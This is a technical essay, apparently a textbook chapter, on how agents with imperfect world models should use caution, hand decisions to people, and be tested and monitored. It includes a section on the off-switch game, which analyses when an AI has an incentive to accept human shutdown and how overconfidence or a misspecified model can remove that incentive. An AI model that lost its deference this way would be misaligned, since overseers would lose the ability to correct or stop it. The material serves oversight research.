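Caution is much easier to justify when there is a fallback action, one known to be tolerable even if the model is wrong. Suppose the cooling store can hold 160 kWh and tomorrow may be hotter than any day in the record. The plan based on the model is still to store 120.8 kWh. Filling the store completely costs 39 more if demand stays below 120.8 kWh, but saves about 253 if demand reaches 150 kWh. If those are the only two possibilities, filling the store is better once the chance of the higher demand exceeds 13%. In the simulated Brisbane plant, leaving the tank idle would give up only the 7.8% that the agent saved.

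Evidence that a fallback action is tolerable must come from a source other than the unreliable world model. Some tasks don't have a tolerable fallback at every moment. A robot halfway down a flight of stairs may fall if it freezes, so its designer would have to train it to reach a stable position before stopping.

A policy needs less caution beforehand if it has a backup that works after the model has failed. If a spare chiller could cover any shortage in the cooling store at a cost of 4 per kWh instead of 9, the best fill would drop from 120.8 to 116.4 kWh and the average daily cost from 18 to 14.

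Caution can also mean waiting, which makes sense if delay does little harm and better information is coming. A morning forecast with half the error would cut the cooling store's average daily cost from 18 to 9. The operator should wait for it if filling in the morning adds less than 9 to the bill. At Lake Mendocino, waiting does little harm when a possible storm is ten days away but can do much more when it is two days away.

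Irreversible harm calls for caution even when it is unlikely, because later successes cannot make up for it. A 1% daily chance of destroying a machine adds up to a 63% chance over 100 days. Keeping the total below 1% over ten years would require a daily chance of less than about 1 in 360,000. An ordinary operating record cannot confirm that such a strict limit is met, since a hundred days without an accident show only that the daily chance is probably below 3%. The designer therefore needs protection that does not depend on the model's probabilities, such as a physical cut-off or a rule that leaves the action to a person.

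## Choosing when to hand the decision to a person

Deferral means that the agent hands a decision to a person instead of acting. The person may know something that the model leaves out, but asking takes their time and delays the action. An agent should therefore defer when

expected cost of acting alone − expected cost with the person's help > cost of asking.

For the cooling store, both expected costs depend on how accurate the forecast is. If the operator knows the correct standard deviation σ and chooses the best fill, the average daily cost is

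(9 + 1) × 0.1755 × σ = 1.755σ,

where 9 and 1 are the costs of a missing and a surplus kWh, and 0.1755 is the height of the standard normal curve at its 90th percentile.

Suppose the agent can pay 10 to call an engineer, whose forecast then replaces its own. The call is worth making if 1.755 times the reduction in the forecast's standard deviation exceeds 10, so the engineer's standard deviation must be at least 5.7 kWh smaller than the agent's. If the agent's is 10 kWh, the engineer's must be 4.3 kWh or less. On a volatile day, when the agent's is 14 kWh, the engineer's can be as high as 8.3 kWh. On a steady day, when the agent's is 6 kWh, only an almost perfect forecast would justify the call.

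### The reject option

The simplest case of this rule is the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. A classifier may decline to answer and incur a fixed penalty c. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states Chow's rule as a theorem that the classifier should decline whenever the expected loss from answering is at least c.

Suppose an agent has to predict whether a chiller will fail tomorrow, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for asking a person. The agent should predict a failure if its probability is above 80%, predict no failure if it is below 20%, and ask in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same loss for asking to show that the agent doesn't need an exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. An error in the probability matters only if it moves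 a case across a threshold. If the agent assigns a probability of 85% to chillers that fail 70% of the time, it predicts failure at an expected loss of 0.3, when the loss from asking would have been 0.2.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is always right. If the engineer is wrong 10% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the agent should ask only when the probability is between 30% and 70%. If asking adds no loss and all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to follow whoever is most likely to be right about the case at hand. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) proves this for any number of experts, extending an earlier result for one. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that one of its deferral rules is equivalent to Chow's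 rule.

### When the agent does not know it is wrong

An agent that applies these rules has to estimate its own error and may get it wrong. Suppose the cooling store's agent assumes its forecast error has a standard deviation of 10 kWh, when the true figure is 20 kWh for the agent and 12 kWh for the engineer. The agent concludes that the engineer is the worse forecaster, so it doesn't call.

| What the agent does | Cost it expects | Actual average cost |
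|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, assuming a deviation of 10 kWh | 18 | 44 |
| Acts alone, knowing that the deviation is 20 kWh | 35 | 35 |
| Calls the engineer | 31 | 31 |

The overconfident agent's loss is 13 higher than if it had asked a person. About 9 of that comes from a safety margin that is too small, and the other 4 from relying on the worse forecast. Overconfidence leads the agent to choose a bad action and also keeps it from asking for help, and a planner that treats the forecast as exact never asks.

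An underconfident agent makes the opposite mistake and asks a person when acting alone would cost less. If it assumes a deviation of 20 kWh when the true figure is 10, it pays 31 to ask, although its own oversized fill would have cost only 26.

Lowering the confidence threshold for asking a person is a crude remedy. An agent that reports 10 kWh both on days when that is correct and on days when the true figure is 20 kWh would have to ask on all of those days or none. To tell the two kinds of day apart, the operator needs evidence other than the agent's estimate.

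### Requests for help based on past errors

Conformal prediction takes that evidence from a record of past errors. It assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets out the main step. Sort N past errors from smallest to largest. The next error is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 possible places among them, so, barring ties, the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest is

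k / (N + 1).

With 99 past errors, tomorrow's error has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest. This holds for any distribution and does not depend on the agent's stated standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is 20 kWh, the 90th smallest error will typically be about 26 kWh above the average. A normal distribution with that 90th percentile has a standard deviation of about 20 kWh, so an agent that used 20 kWh in the deferral rule would call the engineer.

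*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied the idea to robots whose plans come from a large language model. Such planners tend to be confidently wrong, so the paper's system, KnowNo, has the planner give a probability to each of several possible next actions, and the robot asks for help if more than one remains plausible.

The engineers use the record to decide which actions count as plausible. Suppose it contains 199 test tasks with known right answers. They score each task as 1 minus the probability that the planner gave to the right action. If the 180th smallest score is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25, and the kept actions will include the right one in 180/200 = 90% of new tasks. If the planner gives four actions probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, the robot keeps two and asks a person. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, it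 keeps only one and acts without asking.

Now suppose the planner is more overconfident and often gives the right action a very low probability. The 180th smallest score might then be 0.95, so the robot would keep every action with a probability of at least 0.05. It would ask for help in both examples. Past overconfidence makes the robot ask more often, whereas under Chow's rule it would ask less often. KnowNo's guarantee of task completion holds if the person chooses correctly when asked. In tests on simulated and real robots, KnowNo compared favourably with methods that used ensembles or extensive prompt tuning, and the language model needed no further training.

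A 90% guarantee is an average over tasks. A robot could succeed on 98% of common tasks and only 20% of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of its work, and still reach 90% overall. Engineers who care about the rare tasks need to record its success rate on them separately.

Researchers have recently tried to shrink the prediction sets and reduce the harm from assuming exchangeability. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the fixed score with one that a network learns from the situation. This shrinks the sets while keeping the coverage, so a system like KnowNo would ask fewer questions. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to agents that navigate by written directions.

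A robot's own movements can also make its record of past prediction errors unreliable. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that people walk differently when a robot changes its path, so errors recorded under one plan no longer describe those under the next. Updating the record during use can correct this, but only after a long warm-up. The paper's method instead simulates how people would respond to each new plan and recalculates the error bounds. The guarantee then depends on how well the simulator imitates people, so a wrong model can still undermine it.

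Coverage is also a different goal from low decision loss. Under KnowNo's rule, the robot asks for help whenever two actions are plausible, even if the choice between them hardly matters. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that research on conformal prediction has put coverage ahead of properties that decision-makers may want more, such as low decision loss, and that little is known about how people use the resulting sets. An operator could use the conformal bound to estimate the agent's error and still decide when to call a person by comparing the expected losses of calling and not calling.

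### Mentors when mistakes are irreversible

Past errors can't be used to set a safe limit if the first serious error destroys the machine. Theorists have therefore studied agents that can ask a mentor before taking an irreversible step. The mentor is a person or trusted policy whose actions are acceptable.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised Bayesian agent that ranks its candidate models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models. Roughly, it defers to a mentor if that reward is lower than what it expects the mentor to achieve. If the posterior probabilities are 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, an agent with a level of 80% keeps two models, while one with a level of 95% keeps three and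 so defers more often.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause certain kinds of event that have not happened before, even if the designer can't list them. The agent's performance eventually at least matches that of the mentor it asks for help, while the probability of asking falls towards zero. The proof requires the true world to be among the candidate models. If it isn't, the agent may stop asking too soon.

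*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) starts from the mentor's behaviour instead. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it tries to maximise the product of these chances because it cannot recover from even one failure.

Their first result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations, each with one safe and one disastrous action, and knowing the safe action in one situation doesn't help identify it in another. If the agent asks in 990 of them and guesses in the remaining ten, its probability of avoiding disaster is about 1 in 1,000.

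The agent can do much better if the mentor's answers follow a pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn it when mistakes are catastrophic. As the run gets longer, the agent's rate of asking and its shortfall relative to the mentor both approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea behind such an algorithm, in which the agent acts alone if its situation is close to ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. If the measure of closeness includes temperature, a cooling-store agent that had asked only about days up to 33 °C would call the engineer before a day of 39 °C. It would do so even if all its networks agreed on the demand, when a trigger based on disagreement would fail.

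These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor's judgement. They also assume the mentor answers before the agent has to act.

### The off-switch game

So far, the designer has imposed the rule for when the agent asks a person. *The Off-Switch Game* examines whether an agent that wants to serve a person would choose to defer without such a rule. In this 2016 model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

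Let U be the action's value to the person, and let switching the robot off be worth 0. Acting at once has expected value E[U]. If the person always makes the right choice, waiting for their decision has expected value E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower, because the person blocks the action whenever U is negative. Uncertainty about U therefore gives the robot a reason to wait.

Suppose the action is worth +10 if it suits the person and −20 if it harms them. The table shows the robot's expected payoff from each choice.

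| Robot's estimate of the chance of harm | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 6.80 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 8.99 |

With a 20% chance of harm, waiting is better even if the person sometimes errs. At 0.1%, a person who never errs adds only 0.02, and a slightly unreliable one makes waiting look worse than acting. If the true chance is 20% but a misspecified model has led the robot to estimate 0.1%, the robot acts and earns 4 on average, instead of the 6.8 it would have earned by waiting. The person is equally able to catch the harm in both rows, and only the robot's estimate of how much it needs the person changes.

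*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, whereas the original paper assumed restricted forms for both. The choice depends on just five statistics, but the robot has to calculate them from its own beliefs, so a false belief still leads to the wrong choice.

Another criticism is that an AI's incentive to defer depends on what each side can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI has no incentive to defer if it observes everything the person observes. It also warns that simple fixes, such as giving the person more information or the AI less, may backfire. In practice, an agent would have to judge from its own model what the person can see. If an engineer knows that a conference will fill the building tomorrow, but the agent's model has no variable for bookings, the agent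 may conclude that the engineer has nothing to add.

Supporters of the off-switch argument want designers to build agents that stay uncertain about what people value. That helps while the uncertainty lasts, but a Bayesian agent with a misspecified model can lose it as data accumulate. A safer design gives people a right to intervene regardless of what the agent calculates.

### Google's data-centre cooling

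In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, and human operators decided whether to apply them. The operators learned from the system, for instance to spread the cooling load across more equipment, but following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, according to MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube*.

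By August 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use (ITOps Times). If an operator spent two minutes checking each of the 288 daily recommendations, the checks would take more than nine hours a day, while the saving from any single decision would be small.

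Google set up its data centre cooling so that operators needed to use their judgement less often. MediaPost describes two layers of checks. The operators write a list of safety constraints, and the AI system checks each action against it before sending instructions to the data centre. The local control system then checks the instructions against its own constraints. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reports that operators can also take over if an action seems too risky. An overconfident prediction cannot by itself push the cooling outside the limits people have set, but it can still waste energy within them.

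The energy saving was about 12% at first and rose to around 30% over nine months (MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge*). These figures come from Google, and they measure energy use rather than how well the safeguards worked. They show that an AI system can save a good deal of energy without a person approving each action.

### Whether the person is better

The deferral rule requires a measured comparison between person and agent, and one of the best comes from hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast for each storm every six hours. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts for 2025 with those of Google DeepMind's model on identical sets of cases. Each cell below gives the NHC's average error first and the model's second.

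| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific position (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

Three days ahead, the model's position errors were 18% smaller than the National Hurricane Center's (NHC's) in the Atlantic and 14% smaller in the eastern Pacific. The NHC's wind-speed forecasts were about as accurate as the model's in the Atlantic and more accurate in the eastern Pacific. An agent with the model's forecasts would therefore have had little reason to ask a forecaster where a storm was going, but might have asked how strong it would be. The five-day Atlantic figures are based on only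 59 forecasts, many of them overlapping forecasts of the same few storms, so the small difference there is weak evidence that either is better.

The model continued to forecast storm positions more accurately than the NHC in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day position errors were as much as 30% smaller, while its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the NHC's, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, it predicted the time of Hurricane Isaias's landfall in Florida to within a few hours, three days ahead. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that preliminary data for the season still showed its position forecasts to be more accurate than the official ones. The Atlantic data are limited because Isaias was the basin's only hurricane of the year (NOAA's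 *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026)).

Human forecasters may do better than models in the cases that matter most. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the NHC detected more episodes of rapid storm strengthening between 2023 and 2025 than the real-time models it was compared with. DeepMind's model became available only in 2025, so this is weak evidence about how forecasters compare with it. Dan Brown of the NHC told AFP that specialists also use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure, which an algorithm's track forecast doesn't do (eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026)).

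Average error also doesn't account for the disruption caused by changing a forecast. An evacuation is hard to plan if the predicted landfall moves back and forth every six hours, so the NHC accepts slightly larger errors to keep its forecasts steadier. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller position errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner (Local 10).

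NHC forecasters began using AI models as guidance during the 2025 season (National Weather Service), and in 2026 the NHC added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that its specialists consult (eNCA). Comparing the official forecast with the model's is therefore no longer strictly a comparison between people and a model. The official forecast shows what people can do with the model's help, and it repeats some of the model's errors.

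Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose the forecast errors of the cooling store's agent have a standard deviation of 10 kWh and the engineer's have a standard deviation of 12 kWh. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 7.7 kWh and saves 4 a day, even though the engineer is less accurate than the agent. If the correlation is 0.6, the standard deviation is 9.6 kWh and the saving falls to 0.7. At a correlation of 0.83, the engineer's forecast adds nothing. An engineer who inspects the building may therefore be more useful than a more accurate one who starts from the agent's forecast.

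To measure these quantities, an operator should ask the engineer for forecasts on randomly chosen days as well as on days when the agent calls. Otherwise, the engineer's record would cover mostly difficult days and the agent's mostly easy ones, which would make the engineer look worse than they are.

### Slow answers and too many questions

Asking a person can cause much longer delays if many agents ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that slowed responses and added to the congestion.

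The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the stalls an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025).

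Ten remote workers who each need a minute to answer a car's request for help can handle 600 requests an hour, so 300 requests spread over an hour cause little delay. If 1,200 arrive in an hour, 600 are still waiting when it ends, and the last of those will wait another hour. Cars that run the same software tend to become uncertain for the same reason at the same time, so the number of workers needed depends on the busiest hour rather than the average one. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars.

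Stopping to wait is also a poor fallback action in the middle of a road. Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and is now giving the cars information about power cuts so they can proceed more decisively. In terms of the deferral rule, this reduces the agent's error in a known situation, so the agent has less reason to ask.

Too many questions can also make the person less attentive. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 days at the cooling store are seriously abnormal. An alarm catches 18 of them but also rings on 98 normal days. At 10 per call, the 116 calls cost 1,160, so each abnormal day caught has to save at least 64 to justify the alarm. A stricter alarm that catches 12 abnormal days and rings on 10 normal ones costs 220, or about 18 for each abnormal day caught. If the engineer examines every call with the same care, the stricter alarm is better unless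 catching an abnormal day saves more than about 157. But if frequent false alarms lead the engineer to dismiss half of the real ones, the sensitive alarm catches only nine abnormal days, and the stricter one is better however much each catch saves.

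## Testing the policy and repairing the model

The audit before training covers the situations in the previously recorded data. The finished policy reaches different ones, so the designer has to measure the model's errors again there.

Suppose the simulator assumes that all cooling in the store is usable, but warm and cold water mix when the store is fuller, and half of each kWh above 110 kWh is lost. The operator never used to fill the store above 105 kWh, so the old record doesn't show this loss. A policy that fills the store to 120.8 kWh gets only 115.4 kWh out, so the store runs short on 23% of days instead of 10%. If each lost kWh costs 1, the same as each surplus kWh, the average daily cost is 26 instead of the expected 18, although the demand forecast is as accurate as before.

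*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the simulation lemma that averages the model's one-step error over the situations the policy visits in reality. If the error averages 0.001 in the old situations and 0.05 in new ones, and the policy spends 10% of its time in the new ones, the overall average is about 0.006, six times what the first audit found. Measuring this average requires running the policy on the real system.

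### Testing the finished policy

A short supervised trial lets the designer compare the model's predicted return with the policy's actual return, but returns are noisy. With the mixing fault, the store's daily cost has a standard deviation of about 28, so a 25-day average has a standard error of 5.6 and the gap of 8 could easily be chance. After 100 days the standard error is 2.8 and the gap is clear. Comparing intermediate predictions with measurements is much quicker. On the first day that the store empties, the meter reads 115 kWh, while the model predicted 121.

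The designer should also run the policy in a second simulator, built by a different method from different data. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that simulation can be a reliable proxy for trials on real robots. Suppose each of two simulators has a 20% chance of wrongly preferring the new policy to the old controller. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 4%. If they share their errors, it stays at 20%. The second simulator stops being an independent check once the designer has used it to adjust the policy.

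To find out whether the policy uses its uncertainty input, the designer can keep the forecast fixed and replace the stated uncertainty with a constant. In the store example, where forecast errors are 6 kWh on some days and 14 kWh on others, a well-trained policy fills to 115.7 and 125.9 kWh respectively. If the input is always 10 kWh, the policy should fill to 120.8 kWh every day, and the average cost should rise from 16.1 to 18.5. If the fills don't change, the policy isn't using the input, and any caution in its fills is a fixed margin. To find out whether the input was worth adding, the designer also needs a second policy trained without it. Loon's flight tests had no such policy.

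Good averages can hide failures in rare, high-stakes situations. When a quarter of days are hot, a fill of 120.8 kWh leaves the store short on 12% of all days, close to the 10% target, but on 45% of hot days. Twenty hot days are enough to reveal this. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of six or more shortages in 20 days would be about 1%, while at 45% the expected number is nine. Detecting smaller faults takes many more trials. NVIDIA calculates that 90% success in 70 trials gives a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9%, and that narrowing it to about two percentage points on either side takes 1,030 trials.

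The release should come in stages. At first the policy only computes actions that nobody carries out. It then controls one store, or a narrow range of fills, while the old controller provides a matched comparison. Comparing this summer with last summer would mix the effect of the policy with the effect of the weather. Matching is easy for the cooling store because demand doesn't depend on the fill, so an operator who measures all demand can work out what the old rule would have cost on the same day. If the old rule fills to 112.8 kWh, the new one fills to 120.8 kWh, and there is no mixing fault, the new rule saves 7.6 a day. Showing this saving at two standard errors takes about 53 matched days, or about 103 days under each rule if the operator uses separate days. Robot engineers can get a similar benefit by alternating two policies from the same starting positions.

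### Scores tuned on the true environment

Offline reinforcement learning is supposed to use only recorded data, but in benchmarks researchers usually choose its settings by testing trained policies in the true environment, which a real operator cannot do. The NEUBAY team and its rivals chose their settings this way. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, the team tuned the learning rate of the policy's memory and the share of recorded data in training, then reported the best result for each dataset.

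Picking the best score also selects for luck. If 12 settings are equally good and each score is the average of six runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points between runs, the highest score will be about 4.7 points too high on average. Rival methods tuned the same way will be overestimated by a similar amount, so their ranking may not change.

A poor choice of settings can lower the score by far more than this. In NEUBAY, ending imagined runs at the 99th percentile of recorded disagreement instead of the maximum reduced the average score on the D4RL robots from 80.1 to 45.1. An engineer might well choose the 99th percentile as a precaution, and would get only an indirect warning from the recorded data, in the form of value estimates far above any recorded return.

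A fairer benchmark would fix the settings in advance, or give every method the same small number of real trials and count those trials as data. In practice, an engineer can tune the settings in an independently built simulator and save the real trials for testing.

### Ranking robot policies in video simulators

Robotics teams often have many policies to compare and little time on real hardware, so they have begun to compare them inside learned video models. The policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, and the model generates the next image. A person or another AI model then judges whether the robot completed the task. Two early studies, *WorldEval* (2025) and *WorldGym*, found that success rates in such models correlated strongly with those on real robots.

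*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, compares eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials across the whole project. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also edited the scenes to add distracting toys, change the background or introduce an unfamiliar object to pick up, and the simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would cause the most trouble.

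They measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. A policy's violation is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and the metric averages these violations over all policies. If three policies really succeed 60%, 50% and 30% of the time, and the simulator swaps the first two, the violations are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, for a mean of 6.7. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore adds little to the mean.

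In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared eight policies' scores in generated videos with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real robot trials. Across 4,186 videos, the correlation was 0.989, and it improved as the number of trials rose. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies in 90 matched real sessions, but the model received each policy's full action sequence in advance, so the policies could not react to the model's mistakes.

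*PrimeSim* (2026) used a physics simulator as the reference. The paper's video model ranked eight policies correctly and estimated their success rates with an average error of 2.8 points. A rival model underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, which matters because engineers most often need to choose between the best ones.

Some of these correlations may not hold for other policies. *BWM* (2026) and *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the same world models against the same physics simulator, RoboTwin.

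| World model | Correlation in *BWM* | Correlation in *WorldFailBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.986 | 0.173 |
| BWM | 0.978 | 0.039 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.483 | −0.083 |

The first test used five versions of one policy that differed in ability. The second used three versions of that policy and two other policies, and calculated the correlation separately for each task before averaging. Chance cannot explain the low figures, because repeating the runs in the physics simulator gave a correlation of 0.942. The choice of policies may explain part of the gap. Suppose a video model's errors in success rate have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation will be about 0.97 if the real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only 0.71 if they have a standard deviation of 5 points. A high correlation measured on very unequal policies is therefore weak evidence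 of a model's ability to separate similar ones.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for small scene changes that make a policy fail. They selected 60 pairs of similar scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the difference again with fresh runs. The seven video models understated the difference in 95.2% of 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. These models are therefore poor tools for testing the rare situations where a policy fails.

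Some models predict false successes much more often than others. In *MiraBench* (2026), one model predicted success in 60% of clips with a disturbance that should have caused failure, while another never did, though each figure comes from only about 30 clips. A video simulator can still help find dangers. The Gemini team's simulator showed a robot touching a person's hand as it reached for a block, and closing a laptop with scissors on the keyboard. The team saw the same behaviour when it recreated the scenes with real props. A failure in the simulator gives engineers something specific to check, but finding none is weak evidence of safety.

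All these studies ranked policies that engineers had trained elsewhere. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits the simulator's flaws. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends testing simulators with policies that search for such flaws.

### Where to collect new data

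Once tests expose an error, the designer needs data to correct it. A cautious policy is poor at collecting that data because it avoids the situations where the model is uncertain. More examples of failure may not be enough either. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on a policy's recent failures made a model less optimistic by 12.4 points, but it lowered the predicted value of successful actions as well as failing ones.

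Chen and colleagues' method, RECON, trains one cautious policy to do the task and a second, the explorer, to collect data. It is designed for imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A network called a discriminator gives a score D for how closely behaviour resembles the expert's. The two policies receive different rewards in the model:

main policy: D − 10U,
explorer: D + 10UG.

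U is the disagreement among learned models, and G, a number between 0 and 1, estimates whether the main policy could recover from the state the explorer reaches. To calculate G, RECON runs the main policy for five imagined steps from that state and checks whether its behaviour again resembles the expert's as closely as it usually does. The explorer therefore looks for situations that are uncertain but recoverable. It controls 150 of the 500 steps in a training episode, in short bursts, and the engineers remove it before deployment.

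In eight simulated tasks, the team compared RECON with CMIL, a method with the same kind of cautious policy but no explorer. Success rose from 41% with CMIL to 100% with RECON in one maze task, and from 30% to 70% at closing a tap. When the team added a delay to the tap task, RECON succeeded 85% of the time and CMIL 5%. Some results were worse, such as success at hammering under sudden disturbances, which fell from 10% to 4%. The model's 15-step predictions of expert behaviour improved by 7% to 38% in six tasks and hardly changed in the other two. Each average is over three training runs. G also depends on the model being repaired, so it is least reliable far from existing data.

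*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects which recordings to use for retraining a video model. Like Mei and colleagues, it adds a small network that predicts how likely each part of an image is to be accurate. Tasks with lower average confidence get a larger share of the retraining data, and the method picks recordings at random within each task. The network's risk scores correlated with actual error at 0.54 to 0.60.

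The team chose 40% of the candidate recordings, which covered 50 robot tasks. Retraining on them beat eight other selection methods on seven of nine measures. The scene-consistency score, for example, was 0.92, compared with 0.85 for random selection. Giving extra weight to doubtful frames and image regions improved image detail but made scenes less consistent and robot motion less accurate. The team did not train policies in the retrained models, so it is unclear whether better video leads to better decisions. Liu and colleagues warn against using such predictions in place of real tests when safety is at stake.

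A large prediction error may also be irrelevant to the task. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background, which is impossible to predict but which a policy can ignore. Their policy-aware method repeatedly searches for errors that could change a policy's value and retrains the model on new data from each round. On a simulated pendulum, this raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the most sensitive region from 0.178 to 0.081.

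They then trained new policies entirely inside the repaired models. In four control tasks, those policies came close to the best possible return in the target environment. Policies trained in a model built from ordinary reward-seeking data failed in three of the four. But the target environment was a simulator, and each method used a million steps in it. Deliberately steering real equipment towards the model's worst errors could damage it.

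The right method therefore depends on how much harm a failed experiment would do. The operator of the cooling store could fill it to 125 kWh before a mild day, then drain it to measure what comes out. This would waste some cooling but reveal the mixing fault. Testing the same fill for the first time in a heatwave would risk a shortage. After any repair, the designer has to measure the errors again.

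### Monitoring the errors in use

Conditions change after release, so the operator has to keep comparing forecasts with outcomes. If errors grow but stay centred on zero in familiar conditions, the stated uncertainty should increase. Suppose the stated standard deviation is 10 kWh, but errors over the last 30 days had a standard deviation of 14 kWh. A standard deviation estimated from 30 days is uncertain by about 13%, so chance is unlikely to explain a 40% increase. Stating 14 kWh raises the best fill to 125.9 kWh. A learned policy will respond properly only if its training included stated deviations that large.

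A change in the forecast's average error calls for a new correction. If the average error rises from 8 to 14 kWh over 30 days and the daily errors are independent, the change is more than three standard errors. But if errors on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.6, the same change is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the operator should collect more data before changing the correction. Meanwhile, the operator can reasonably widen the stated uncertainty slightly.

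Widening the stated uncertainty does not help when the model is wrong about what the actions do. If an operator widened the uncertainty in response to the mixing fault until shortages fell back to 10%, the store would be filled to 131.6 kWh. The average daily cost would rise from 26 to 28 because so much of the extra cooling is lost. If forecast errors look normal but the policy does worse than its matched control, the operator should withdraw it and return to the old controller. The operator should do the same when conditions move outside the record, since the record doesn't show how wide the uncertainty should be.

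The operator should decide in advance when to withdraw the policy. If the chance of a shortage is 10% each day, eight or more shortages in 30 days would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, or about once in ten years. With the mixing fault, that many would occur in about 40% of 30-day periods, so the operator would usually detect the fault within three months. An extreme error justifies stopping after a single day. For example, demand of 150 kWh is 4.2 standard deviations above the corrected forecast, which should happen about once in 200 years.

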